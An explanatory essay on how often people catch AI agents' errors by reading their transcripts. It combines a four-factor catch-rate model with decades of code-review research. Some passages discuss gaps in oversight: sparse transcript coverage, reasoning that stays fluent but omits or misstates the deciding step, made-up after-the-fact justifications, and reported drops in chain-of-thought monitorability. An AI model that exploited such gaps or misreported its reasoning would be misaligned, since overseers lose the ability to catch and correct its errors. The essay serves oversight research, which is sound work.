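# How many errors do people catch by reading AI agent transcripts?

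## What has to happen for a reader to catch an error

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself in a series of steps. Unlike a chatbot, it uses tools such as web browsers and code interpreters, runs in a loop, and works out for itself how to do the task (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, 2026). As it works, it leaves a written record called a transcript. This typically contains the task instruction, the agent's comments, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government. Many transcripts also include the model's step-by-step reasoning, known as its chain of thought. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents pass work to one another, and each leaves its own transcript.

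Suppose an office wants to buy 400 chairs from the cheaper of two suppliers and uses three AI agents to choose one. The first supplier's page lists a chair at €96, or €84 for orders above 500, and the research agent writes down €84. The comparison agent multiplies €84 by 400, gets €33,600, and ranks that supplier ahead of the second, which charges €88 per chair, or €35,200 in all. The writing agent puts the ranking in a report. The office orders from the first supplier, which charges €96 per chair, or €38,400 in all.

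Only the research agent's transcript contains evidence of the mistake. It includes the text of the page, with both prices, just above the wrong note. The comparison agent's transcript starts from €84, and its arithmetic is right. The writing agent's transcript contains only totals. Someone who carefully read the report and the last two transcripts could not catch the error without checking the supplier's prices.

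A common argument in AI safety is that people can find mistakes like this one as long as transcripts stay readable. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from December 2023, makes this argument and includes "legibility of agent activity" among its seven recommended practices. The reasoning is that the more users know about what an agent did and why, the more easily they can see that something has gone wrong and step in, during the run or afterwards. OpenAI cautions that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, that the text may grow too long for anyone to follow, and that users may not have time to go through the logs. These problems are quite different, so it helps to consider each step between an error and its correction separately.

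### Four factors

For a reader to catch an error, somebody has to open the transcript, the error has to show in the text, the reader has to notice it, and the reader has to act on it by reporting or fixing it. The chance of a catch is the product of the four:

P(catch) = P(opens) × P(shows) × P(notices) × P(acts)

Each factor is a share of the cases that survived the factors before it, so the factors multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people open 10% of transcripts, 80% of the errors in those leave something visible, readers notice half of what is visible, and they act on 90% of what they notice. Readers would then act on 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.036, or 3.6%, of all errors, which is 36 out of 1,000.

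Coverage is the share of all transcripts that a person reads, here 10%. The detection rate is the share of errors in those transcripts that the reader reports, here 36%. Multiplying the two gives 3.6%, so one person can say that reading catches 36% of errors and another can say 3.6% about the same office. The multiplication is exact for one group of readers and one set of transcripts, but it is less reliable when the two rates come from different studies. For instance, if people open the transcripts that already look suspicious, the 10% they open will contain more than 10% of the errors.

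Readers miss errors at each of these points. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and three participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart in the browser held two. A different participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Several others looked mainly at the final result and did not read the record of steps. Twelve people are too few to estimate how often any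 of this happens.

Whether a text shows an error is a separate question from whether a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the two separately, as "legibility", which is how well a person can follow the reasoning, and "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Reasoning in a language the reader does not know can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. The opposite case is more worrying for an overseer, because a fluent text that omits the deciding step gives the reader no reason to stop and check.

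Making transcripts more legible can raise two of the four numbers, since fuller records show more errors and clearer records make them easier to notice. If both reached 100%, the example would give 0.10 × 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 9%. The other 900 errors are in transcripts nobody opened, so better writing can't help readers catch them. Doubling the number of transcripts opened, without changing the text, gives 7.2%.

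If each text is quicker to check, reviewers have time to check more of them. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tested an interface that picks out the web pages an agent's answer is based on. Among tasks that participants got right, the average time fell from 168 to 130 seconds. If reviewers used all the time saved to check more transcripts, coverage of 10% would rise to about 13%. But they may well use the time for something else. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), several software practitioners said that they skip an agent's reasoning or give up on it because it takes too much time or attention. One felt that following it closely made a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with seventeen developers whose oversight consisted of spot checks and rules of thumb.

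### What a readable transcript adds

Readers would catch some errors without any transcript. The value of legibility is therefore the number of errors people catch with a readable transcript minus the number the same people would catch from the final output alone. Suppose that with only the final reports, the office's reviewers would have caught 15 of the 100 errors in the runs they checked, because a total looked odd or they happened to know the price. With transcripts they caught 36. The value of legibility is then 21 errors per 1,000, or 2.1 percentage points, and the full 3.6% would overstate it.

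A count of errors caught by reading transcripts should exclude errors that people caught in other ways. In the *HANSEL* study, participants using the ordinary interface could see the agent's full list of steps. But in about a quarter of the trials that ended in a correct answer, they went straight to their own browser and redid the task from scratch, so any errors they caught that way did not come from reading the transcript.

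There are good reasons to expect the difference to be positive. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that flawed outputs often look complete and plausible, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. The chair report is an example. But the difference could also be negative. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A transcript falsely reassures such readers, and if there are enough of them, it could reduce the total number of errors caught.

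Researchers who work on AI monitors, models that read transcripts and flag some of them for people, have a similar measure. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The reasoning must exist, be readable, be faithful to what the model computed, allow a monitor to catch harm, and add something to what the monitor could see from actions alone, which they call "uplift". Their baseline is more generous than the one used here, because a monitor that sees every action already has a good part of the transcript. They don't cover whether the monitor runs on all the relevant traffic, which corresponds to whether anyone opens the transcript when the readers are people.

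Readers also can't assume that a model's reasoning will be readable. Davies and Bearman collect recent statements from developers about this. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its past models, though the model's reasoning remained legible.

### Code as the nearest measured comparison

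Studies of people reading agents' transcripts are few, recent and small, but research on code reading goes back to the 1970s, when IBM introduced formal inspections. It includes controlled experiments and company records. Reading code resembles reading transcripts in the most important ways. In both, the reader searches a long, mostly correct technical text for a few places where it departs from what somebody wanted, and has to remember earlier parts to judge later ones. Code reading is also easier to study, because researchers can insert a bug, run the program to confirm that it fails, and then see who finds the bug.

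A bug stays in code that will run again until someone removes it. A transcript, unlike code, is a record of what the agent already did, and a wrong step in it may be harmless because the agent corrected it later. A reader who finds a wrong step must therefore also work out whether the agent fixed it.

Transcripts are also long and repetitive. The AI Security Institute produced 6,390 of them in a single study of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, many the length of a novel. For *HANSEL*, two researchers went through 96 web-browsing runs step by step. The runs averaged 12.26 steps, and only about a quarter of those (3.09) were needed to verify the answer. Most of the rest was scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Programmers generally delete their failed attempts before asking a colleague to read their code, but a transcript includes the agent's.

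The largest difference from code review is probably that a transcript is full of statements about things the reader cannot see. A code reviewer can usually run the program, but a transcript reader who wants to know whether there were two items in the cart has to check the cart, which may have changed since. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), experts diagnosing failed runs had to visit the websites themselves to tell whether an agent had missed the information or the site had never offered it. OpenAI warns that a model's after-the-fact justification is likely to be made up, so asking the agent is no substitute for asking a colleague who wrote some code.

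Some errors are easier to catch in a transcript than in code, because much of a transcript is in plain language and the tool's output sometimes appears right next to the agent's misreading of it, as with the chairs. On balance, though, detection rates for code probably overstate the share of errors that readers catch in transcripts.

### Counting the errors that nobody found

A detection rate is hard to measure because it requires knowing how many errors there were in total. A reviewer who reports four errors has done well if there were five and badly if there were forty. Records of ordinary work include only the errors that somebody eventually found, so a rate calculated from them is too high by an unknown amount. Researchers usually deal with this by planting errors, so that they know how many there are. Mitchell and colleagues propose also planting known errors ("canaries") in an agent's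 output during live oversight, to check whether the overseer is still paying attention. A weakness of planting errors is that the researcher chooses how hard they are to see.

The same reader of agent transcripts will look far less observant in a study that counts every error than in one that counts only the errors that ruined the result, because agents often make mistakes and still reach the right answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several models discuss a question over multiple rounds. A model labeled the errors in 500 debates that ended in the right answer, without seeing the outcomes, and found at least one in 91.2% of them. Mistakes in using tools or evidence, the kind a research agent makes, appeared in 39% of the successful debates and 38% of the failed ones. The main difference in the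 failed debates was that the agents did not recover from their errors.

### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

Someone who knows the right answer can tell that a run failed without reading its transcript, but that doesn't identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call a step in a failed run a decisive error if replacing one agent's action at that step with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, they count the earliest as the cause. In the chair example, correcting €84 to €96 reverses the ranking, so the research agent's note is a decisive error. The comparison agent could also have prevented the failure by looking the price up again, but the note counts as the cause because it came first.

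Identifying the step that caused a failure is considerably harder than identifying the agent responsible, at least for models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of failed runs and asked which step was responsible. On shorter runs, averaging 9 steps, Claude Opus 5 picked the right agent in 67% of cases and the right step in 51%. On longer runs, averaging 29 steps, it picked the right agent in 82% of cases but the right step in only 36%. Experts may also disagree about which step was responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides a benchmark of 289 runs that allows for more than one expert view of where things went wrong.

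The distinction affects how much readable transcripts help, because a known failure raises the first factor, the chance that somebody opens the transcript. Once the €38,400 bill arrives, somebody has a reason to open the research agent's transcript, so that chance goes from 10% to nearly 100%, and readability can help as much as it ever will. Before the bill arrives, nobody has that reason. In the tests of multi-agent systems reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures were quiet in this way: the system finished normally, the output looked plausible, and the fault came to light only when a person inspected it.

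## Experiments that count the bugs reviewers find

To measure how often readers notice quiet errors, researchers have given programmers code with known bugs and counted the bugs each person reports. Every participant opens the code, and every bug is in the text, so two of the four factors are 100%. The detection rate then depends only on whether readers notice the bugs and report them.

### What one reader finds

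Glenford Myers ran an early experiment of this kind during a course for IBM employees and published it in 1978. The program he used had 63 statements, arranged text into lines, and contained 15 bugs. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes how Myers divided 59 developers into three groups. Two groups of 16 tested the program by running it, one with the source code and one without, and had no time limit. The other 27 developers formed nine teams of three, whose members read the code separately and then met for up to 90 minutes.

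On average, participants found about a third of the bugs, and the differences between the methods were not significant, so three people reading together did about as well as one person testing. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, reports that the reading teams spent 75 person-minutes per bug, compared with 37 for testers without the source code and 29 for testers with it. Myers assigned people to groups by experience rather than at random, so the comparison between methods is weaker evidence than the overall rate.

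Many of the testers in this experiment overlooked failures that their own tests had produced. Hetzel had found the same thing in 1976 with 39 graduate students and professionals, who had up to four and a half hours per program and earned more if they did well. They noticed only about half of the failures that appeared in their test output. This is discouraging for people who read transcripts, because the evidence of a mistake is often a line of tool output that they have to recognize as wrong.

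Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, got better results from reading by teaching people a method for it. The reader writes down what each small block of code does, combines the descriptions until they cover the whole program, and compares the result with the specification. The participants included 32 professional programmers, with an average of ten years' experience, from NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. Each of these professionals read one program and tested two others. The programs were 147 to 365 lines long and had seven to twelve bugs each. Reading found 16 percentage points more of the bugs than testing did (95% confidence interval 10 to 22), in about the same time.

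Wagner lists mean detection rates of 59%, 38% and 57% for readers in three rounds of this experiment. The first two appear to be the rounds with students, 42 in all, and the last appears to be the round with professionals. The standard deviation in the last round was 21 percentage points. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of these experienced programmers found less than 36% of the bugs or more than 78%. Some of that spread arose because participants found a larger share of the bugs in some programs than in others.

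Detection also depended on the kind of bug. According to Wagner's figures for the same experiment, readers found about 71% of computation bugs, such as a wrong arithmetic operator, but only 21% of data bugs, such as a wrong index for the last element of a list. The same readers can therefore have very different detection rates depending on which bugs are planted.

Basili and Selby also asked the professionals to estimate what share of the bugs they had found, and readers estimated more accurately than testers. This is mildly encouraging, because an overseer who knows how much a reader has probably missed can at least ask for another review.

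Other experiments in Wagner's survey gave similar results. Biffl and colleagues measured a mean detection rate of 45%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and in another experiment individual inspectors averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 11. Wagner's average over all the studies is lower, at 34%, but it mixes experiments with company records and weights every figure equally, even when many come from one experiment. A range of 40% to 60% seems fair for a prepared reader checking a short program against a specification. Myers's teams, who had no particular method, did worse even with three readers each.

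### What readers are told to look for

Security bugs are particularly easy to miss because vulnerable code usually works until somebody attacks it. In an experiment published in 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at it. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ partly in how willing they are to report something they aren't sure about.

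Braz and colleagues (2021) studied one common vulnerability, improper input validation, in which a program accepts outside data without properly checking it. They showed code containing it to 146 people online, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Many of those who missed it at first found it after the researchers warned them that it was there, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still could not. A warning therefore helps people who miss a bug because they weren't looking for it, but not people who lack the knowledge to recognize it. Someone who opens a transcript because they know the run failed is in much the same position as the participants after the warning.

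In a second experiment, with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked some reviewers to focus on security. This made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the checklist was tailored to the code under review.

Instructions also helped reviewers find defects in requirements documents, which state what a program is supposed to do. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) describes an experiment in which 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers worked in teams of three. Some reviewers followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions, while others used a general checklist or no particular method. Teams using the procedures found the most defects, and teams using the checklist did no better than those with no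 method. Reviewers who followed a procedure were better at finding the class of defect they were looking for and no worse at finding the rest.

These results suggest giving transcript readers a specific job, such as checking every price in an agent's notes against the page it came from. A reader doing that would have caught the €84 chair. But somebody has to guess beforehand what kind of mistake the agent is likely to make.

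### Adding readers

If one reader misses most of the errors, an obvious remedy is to add more readers. Suppose each reader has a probability q of catching a given error, and whether one reader catches it has no bearing on whether another does. Each reader misses it with probability 1 − q, so all k readers miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one of them catches it is therefore:

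P(at least one catches it) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.4, two readers catch 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the errors, three catch 78% and four catch 87%.

The real gain is smaller because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reader catches 70% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader catches only 10%. One reader still catches 40% overall. Two readers catch 91% of the easy errors but only 19% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. The second reader spends much of the time finding easy errors that the first reader already found.

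| Readers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 67% |
| 8 | 98% | 78% |

In this example, eight readers with the same blind spots catch only as many errors as three would if every error were equally hard to find. Biffl and colleagues may have seen this effect when they had people inspect the same material twice. Wagner reports that the mean detection rate fell from 45% in the first inspection to 37% in the second. The bugs left after the first inspection may have been harder to find, but tired or bored inspectors would produce the same drop.

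Separate teams find different faults, and software engineers have tried to exploit this. In 1990 Martin and Tsai proposed N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document separately and one moderator merges their reports. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, note that the method will find more faults than a single inspection unless the teams completely duplicate each other's work, but that it costs far more. In Myers's earlier *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, the best methods for both cost and number of bugs found used pairs of people who tested separately and then combined their findings.

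Pooling several teams' findings doesn't always help much. In *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (1995), Lim and colleagues had three teams of two inspect the same four programs, each between 573 and 906 lines long. The programs had 16 known bugs in total, and these were hard to find. Each program had already run on more than a million random test inputs, and on average the programs gave the right answer over 99.99% of the time. The teams found 7, 2 and 13 of the bugs. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have found about 91% of the bugs, or 14 to 15. They found 13, so the two weaker teams added nothing to the strongest team's list of known bugs. One of the weaker teams did find a new bug that all the earlier testing and reading had missed.

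Experience doesn't explain the large gap between those teams. The team that found 2 bugs had two engineers with four years each in industry, while the team that found 13 had two graduate students, one of whom had never worked in industry. Spending more hours on an inspection didn't lead to significantly more finds either. Three teams are too few to show that experience is useless, but they do show that a single reader or team can be very unrepresentative of readers in general.

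When staff time is limited, giving one agent transcript a second reader means leaving another unread. Suppose an office's transcripts contain 1,000 errors, spread evenly, and the staff have time to read 10% of the transcripts. If one person reads each transcript and catches 40% of its errors, the staff catch 40 errors. If they read in pairs, they can cover only 5% of the transcripts, which contain 50 errors. Even if the two readers miss errors independently, they catch 64% of those, or 32. Having each person read a different transcript therefore catches more errors in total, but pairs make sense for the few transcripts where a missed error would do serious harm.

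### Two reviewers or four at Lucent

Porter and colleagues tested the effect of extra reviewers during a real project at Lucent Technologies, where a team was building a compiler for programmers of telephone switches. Over 18 months, they followed 88 inspections of the project's code. For each piece of code, typically about 300 lines, they randomly assigned either one or two teams, with one, two or four reviewers per team. With two teams, they also varied whether the code's author had to fix the bugs the first team found before the second team started. The reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 developers who had each been with the organization for at least five years.

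Reviewers working alone found fewer bugs than teams of two, and the researchers stopped using lone reviewers after seven inspections. But teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two separate teams didn't help either, although supporters of N-fold inspection would expect it to. These comparisons use bugs found per thousand lines (the median was 12) rather than a true detection rate, because nobody knew how many bugs the code contained.

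Four reviewers did no better than two, which is hard to explain because reviewers on the same team rarely found the same bug before their meeting. The median overlap was zero for both team sizes. If four reviewers each found 40% of the bugs independently, about 60% of the bugs on their combined list would have been found by at least two of them. The Lucent reviewers therefore probably each found well under 40%, or looked for different things. In either case, two more reviewers should have added many bugs to the list.

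Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, possibly including reports of real bugs. Chance could also explain the result, since only 13 inspections had a single team of four and a typical piece of code yielded about four bugs. The researchers had calculated that as few as five inspections of each type would reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the detection rate. But they based this on simulated code with at least 53 bugs per thousand lines, more than four times the density that reviewers found. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that four reviewers are twice as useful as two, but the extra two may still help.

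### The reviewers matter more than the procedure

The number of bugs found varied widely between inspections, even under the same arrangement. Porter, Siy and colleagues looked for the reasons in a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997). The size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. Team size, the number of teams and the timing of repairs together explained only 3%, according to Porter and Votta.

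Some of this has little to do with reading skill, since longer code has more bugs to find and some parts of a compiler are harder to write than others. Whether the two reviewers took part is more relevant. It accounted for about 18% of the variation in bugs found, going by the figures in the follow-up's statistical analysis. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked these two from the pool of 11 by searching the same 88 inspections for the factors that best explained the results.

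Some weak reviewers reported very few problems of any kind. Others reported many, but their colleagues rejected most of them at the meeting, or the problems were about style. A long report therefore didn't mean that the reviewer had found many bugs.

An average detection rate can therefore be badly wrong for any particular office. If only two people there read agents' transcripts, the share of errors they catch depends mostly on who they are. The office could measure that share by planting errors, but it would need a fair number of them, because a reader who catches 40% of errors in the long run will find two or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

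### What meetings add

Inspection teams traditionally meet after reading the code because discussion is supposed to reveal bugs nobody would find alone. At Lucent, reviewers first noticed 30% of the bugs at the meeting. Votta had earlier found a figure of about 5% in inspections of software designs. Neither number measures how many bugs the reviewers would have missed without meetings, since they might have found the same bugs by spending that time reading.

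Porter and Johnson tested that possibility with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers, in an experiment that Porter and Votta summarize. Some participants read a document alone and then met as a team, while others read it alone twice. Those who read it twice found more defects. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on this research, adds that only 5 of the 42 defects turned up more often with meetings than without, and the difference was statistically significant for just one. The slides also mention a case study of 3,000 industrial inspections in which those without meetings were as effective as those with them.

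Meetings are more useful for removing false alarms. Of the problems that Lucent reviewers wrote down while preparing, only 13% were bugs that affected how the program worked. Meetings removed about a quarter of the reports. Of the problems that remained, only 18% were such bugs, while 60% concerned style or readability and 22% needed no change. An office that asks people to flag anything suspicious in a transcript should expect a similar proportion of doubtful reports, and someone will need time to sort through them.

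### Short programs with many bugs

The use of students, a common objection to experiments like these, seems to be a minor problem here. In Basili and Selby's experiment, one group of students did about as well at reading as the professionals and the other did worse. The professionals at Lucent also had a lot of room for improvement.

A bigger concern is that transcripts are often much longer than the programs in these experiments, which ran from 63 statements to about 900 lines. Participants often had hours for one program. People reading transcripts under time pressure will read faster than that, and company inspection records show that faster reading is associated with finding fewer bugs. Participants also usually had a specification of exactly what the program should do, whereas a person who asks an agent to find the best supplier has rarely written down what would count as a mistake.

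The programs in Basili and Selby's experiments were harder to read than usual because they contained no comments, the plain-language notes that programmers leave to explain their code. Basili and Selby describe this as a worst case for the readers. An agent's transcript is full of such explanations, which help the reader unless they are inaccurate and therefore misleading.

The experiments probably overstate how well people catch errors, mainly because the programs contained so many bugs. Myers's program had roughly one bug for every four statements. Basili and Selby used a version of the same program with one bug for every 19 lines. At Lucent, in ordinary work, reviewers found about one for every 83 lines, though the code certainly contained more. Participants in the experiments knew they were looking for bugs and soon found some, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Most transcripts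 in a working office may contain no error that matters, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

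## Company inspection records and the limits on reading speed

Since the 1970s, companies have recorded the bugs their staff found by inspecting code for real products. These bugs arose naturally, unlike the planted bugs in the experiments. But nobody knows how many bugs the code contained, so most of the detection rates that companies report are too high.

### Inspections at IBM

Most of these companies used some version of the procedure in Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1976. A team normally has four members: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from another project, who runs the meeting. The team inspects the design before coding starts and the code before testing starts.

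A design inspection starts with an overview by the designer, which code inspections skip. Each member then studies the material alone, using a list of the types of errors found in recent inspections and the clues for spotting them. At the meeting, one member paraphrases the material aloud, covering every branch of the logic, and the others interrupt with questions. When the team recognizes an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the team moves on without trying to solve it. Afterwards the author fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

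For operating-system code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines per hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, a team of four spends about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines, not counting repairs. Fagan also limits meetings to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that until they had done something else for a while.

Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is a detection rate, though in practice Fagan had to divide by the number of errors found so far. The highest figure in the article comes from a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna. The design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later checks before the acceptance test found 8 more per thousand. No others were found in the acceptance test or in six months of use, so the inspections had caught 38 of every 46 known errors, or 82%.

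That figure combines two inspections by teams of three to five people, so one person reading the code once would probably have found much less. It is also correct only if no errors were left after six months. If there were another 20 errors per thousand statements, the share would be 58%. The Aetna teams read 709 statements per hour when preparing for code inspections, more than five times Fagan's rate for operating-system code. The program may have been easier to read, but it's also possible that the inspectors and the testers both missed many errors.

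### Later company records

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed planetary missions for NASA, adopted a version of Fagan's procedure in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from the first three years. Only 34 were of code, and the rest were of requirements, designs and test documents. The average inspection covered 35 pages, took 27.7 hours of staff time, and found 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones.

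The laboratory did not estimate how many defects its inspections missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these records. Kelly and colleagues also left out 11 inspections that broke the procedure's basic rules. The averages therefore describe properly conducted inspections, which may be better than those in an ordinary office.

At the computer maker Bull, inspections on one project found 70% of all the defects known by the end of system testing, according to *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995), which cites *Lessons from three years of inspection data* (Weller, 1993).

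Weller (1999), in *Defect Management in Development and Test*, shows how easily such a share can be wrong. The figures in this second example are altered but representative of real projects. Bull predicted the number of bugs in a product from its planned size and from past projects, and expected inspections to find 60% of them. Inspections seemed to find 70%, but the finished code was 13% larger than planned. If the number of bugs grew in proportion, the inspectors had found about 62%.

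| Software | Share found by inspections | Out of all errors found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna, COBOL program | 82% | up to six months of use | Fagan |
| IBM, operating-system component | about 67% | during development | Fagan |
| IBM, 6,000-line program | 93% | over the program's life | Porter and colleagues |
| Bull, project reported in 1993 | 70% | by the end of system testing | Porter and colleagues |
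| Hewlett-Packard, typical project | 60–70% | period not given | Wagner |
| Space shuttle | 93% | period not given | Wagner |

The space shuttle's 92.7% is the highest figure in Wagner's survey, and it combines more than one round of inspection. The lowest is 8.5%, for up to two hours of reading in an experiment by Biffl and Halling. Almost all the company figures are higher than the 40% to 60% of errors that individual readers typically catch in experiments. Some of that gap must be real, since company teams have several members, know the product and often inspect the design as well as the code. But the company figures are also higher because they leave out errors that nobody ever found.

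Finding many bugs may also not help customers much. Porter and colleagues describe an organization where inspections had reduced the number of bugs testers found but barely changed the number customers reported. Rifkin and Deimel gave one group of developers there a day and a half of training in reading programs. Customer reports about that group's software then fell by 90%, while reports about two other groups' software didn't change. An effect that large from so little training is a bit suspicious, especially with only three groups. Still, the case suggests that the earlier inspections had mostly caught bugs that testing would have caught anyway.

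### Estimating the errors that are left

When two people separately list the errors they find in the same material, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology, where researchers mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

Suppose reader A finds 12 errors in a transcript, reader B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12, so B seems to catch about half of the errors. If B's 10 are half of all the errors, there are about 20. In general:

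estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

A and B found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain. This estimate is very rough because it depends heavily on how many errors both of them found. If they had found only four errors in common, the estimated total would be 30.

The method assumes that the errors A found are no easier for B to find than the ones A missed, which is usually false. In the earlier example, half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reader has a 70% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Out of 100 errors, each reader finds 40, and both find about 25 of the same errors, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then (40 × 40) ÷ 25 = 64. The readers have found 55 different errors, so they would conclude that 9 are left, when 45 are left.

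One experiment that Porter and colleagues describe suggests how many errors can be hard for everyone to find. Nine teams of three graduate students inspected a requirements document with 99 planted errors. The average team found 35% of them. If all the errors had been equally hard to find and the teams had missed them independently, the nine teams together would have missed about 2. They missed about 22, after 324 person-hours of work.

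Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of errors if the two readers looked for different things and so found few of the same errors. If they found none of the same errors, which was common among reviewers at Lucent, the formula gives no answer. Assigning each reader a different kind of error is otherwise a good idea, but an office that does so can't rely on this method.

### Recommended speeds

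Advice on how fast to read code varies about fivefold. At IBM, Buck compared 106 inspections of the same piece of COBOL code and found that teams that read fewer than 125 lines per hour found significantly more defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) supports a limit of 200 lines per hour for programmers reviewing their own work. Programmers who kept to that limit found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs. The software company Smart Bear recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines per hour.

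These numbers aren't fully comparable because some apply to preparation and others to meetings, and companies count lines differently. Most of the preparation rates in one group of Bull inspections were between 250 and 350 lines per hour, but Weller counted comments as lines. Without comments, the rates were 40% lower.

The recommended reading speed for ordinary documents is even slower. Wagner cites several authors who put the best speed at about one page per hour, and one of them defines a page as 300 words. At that speed, a 90,000-word agent transcript would take 300 hours to read, so reading many transcripts this way is impractical.

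McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, a 2004 article based on a project at Lockheed Martin, gives a formula for what faster reading costs. If R is the number of lines a person prepares per hour, then:

share of errors found = 1 − 0.00075 × R

McCann's regression gives detection rates of 91% at 125 lines per hour, 85% at 200 and 70% at 400. These rates again count only errors that somebody eventually discovered, so the true rates would be lower. McCann also replaced the project's confidential data with simulated data that had the same characteristics. The regression seems to rest on only eight or nine data points, judging by the cutoff in McCann's significance test.

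McCann then works out the cheapest speed. In the example, inspecting 1,000 lines at speed R takes about 4,000 ÷ R hours. The code contains 40 errors, of which the inspectors miss 0.03 × R, and each missed error costs 16 hours more to fix in testing than it would have in the inspection. Missed errors therefore cost 0.48 × R hours. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal:

4,000 ÷ R = 0.48 × R, so R ≈ 91 lines per hour

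At 91 lines per hour, inspection and missed errors each take up about 44 hours. At 300 lines per hour, inspection takes only 13 hours, but missed errors take up 144. The best speed depends on how much harm a missed error does. If each one took up a quarter as much time, the speed with the lowest total time would be twice as high.

This calculation assumes that somebody will read all of the code. If an office has time to read only a small part of its agents' transcripts, it may want its readers to catch as many errors as possible per hour, and that means going much faster. Under McCann's formula, the number of errors caught per hour is proportional to R × (1 − 0.00075 × R), which is highest at about 667 lines per hour. A reader going that fast would catch only half of the errors in each transcript, but nearly four times as many in total as someone going at 91. I wouldn't expect the exact number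 to hold for transcripts, 

since 667 is well above the speeds in McCann's charts and the formula ignores the time it takes to write up each error. But when most transcripts go unread, a quick look at many of them can catch more errors than a careful reading of a few.

### Smart Bear's study at Cisco

The advice to review no more than 400 lines at a time comes largely from Smart Bear, a company that sells a code review tool. Smart Bear analyzed ten months of reviews by 50 Cisco developers who used the tool. Its summary, CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, ending in May 2006.

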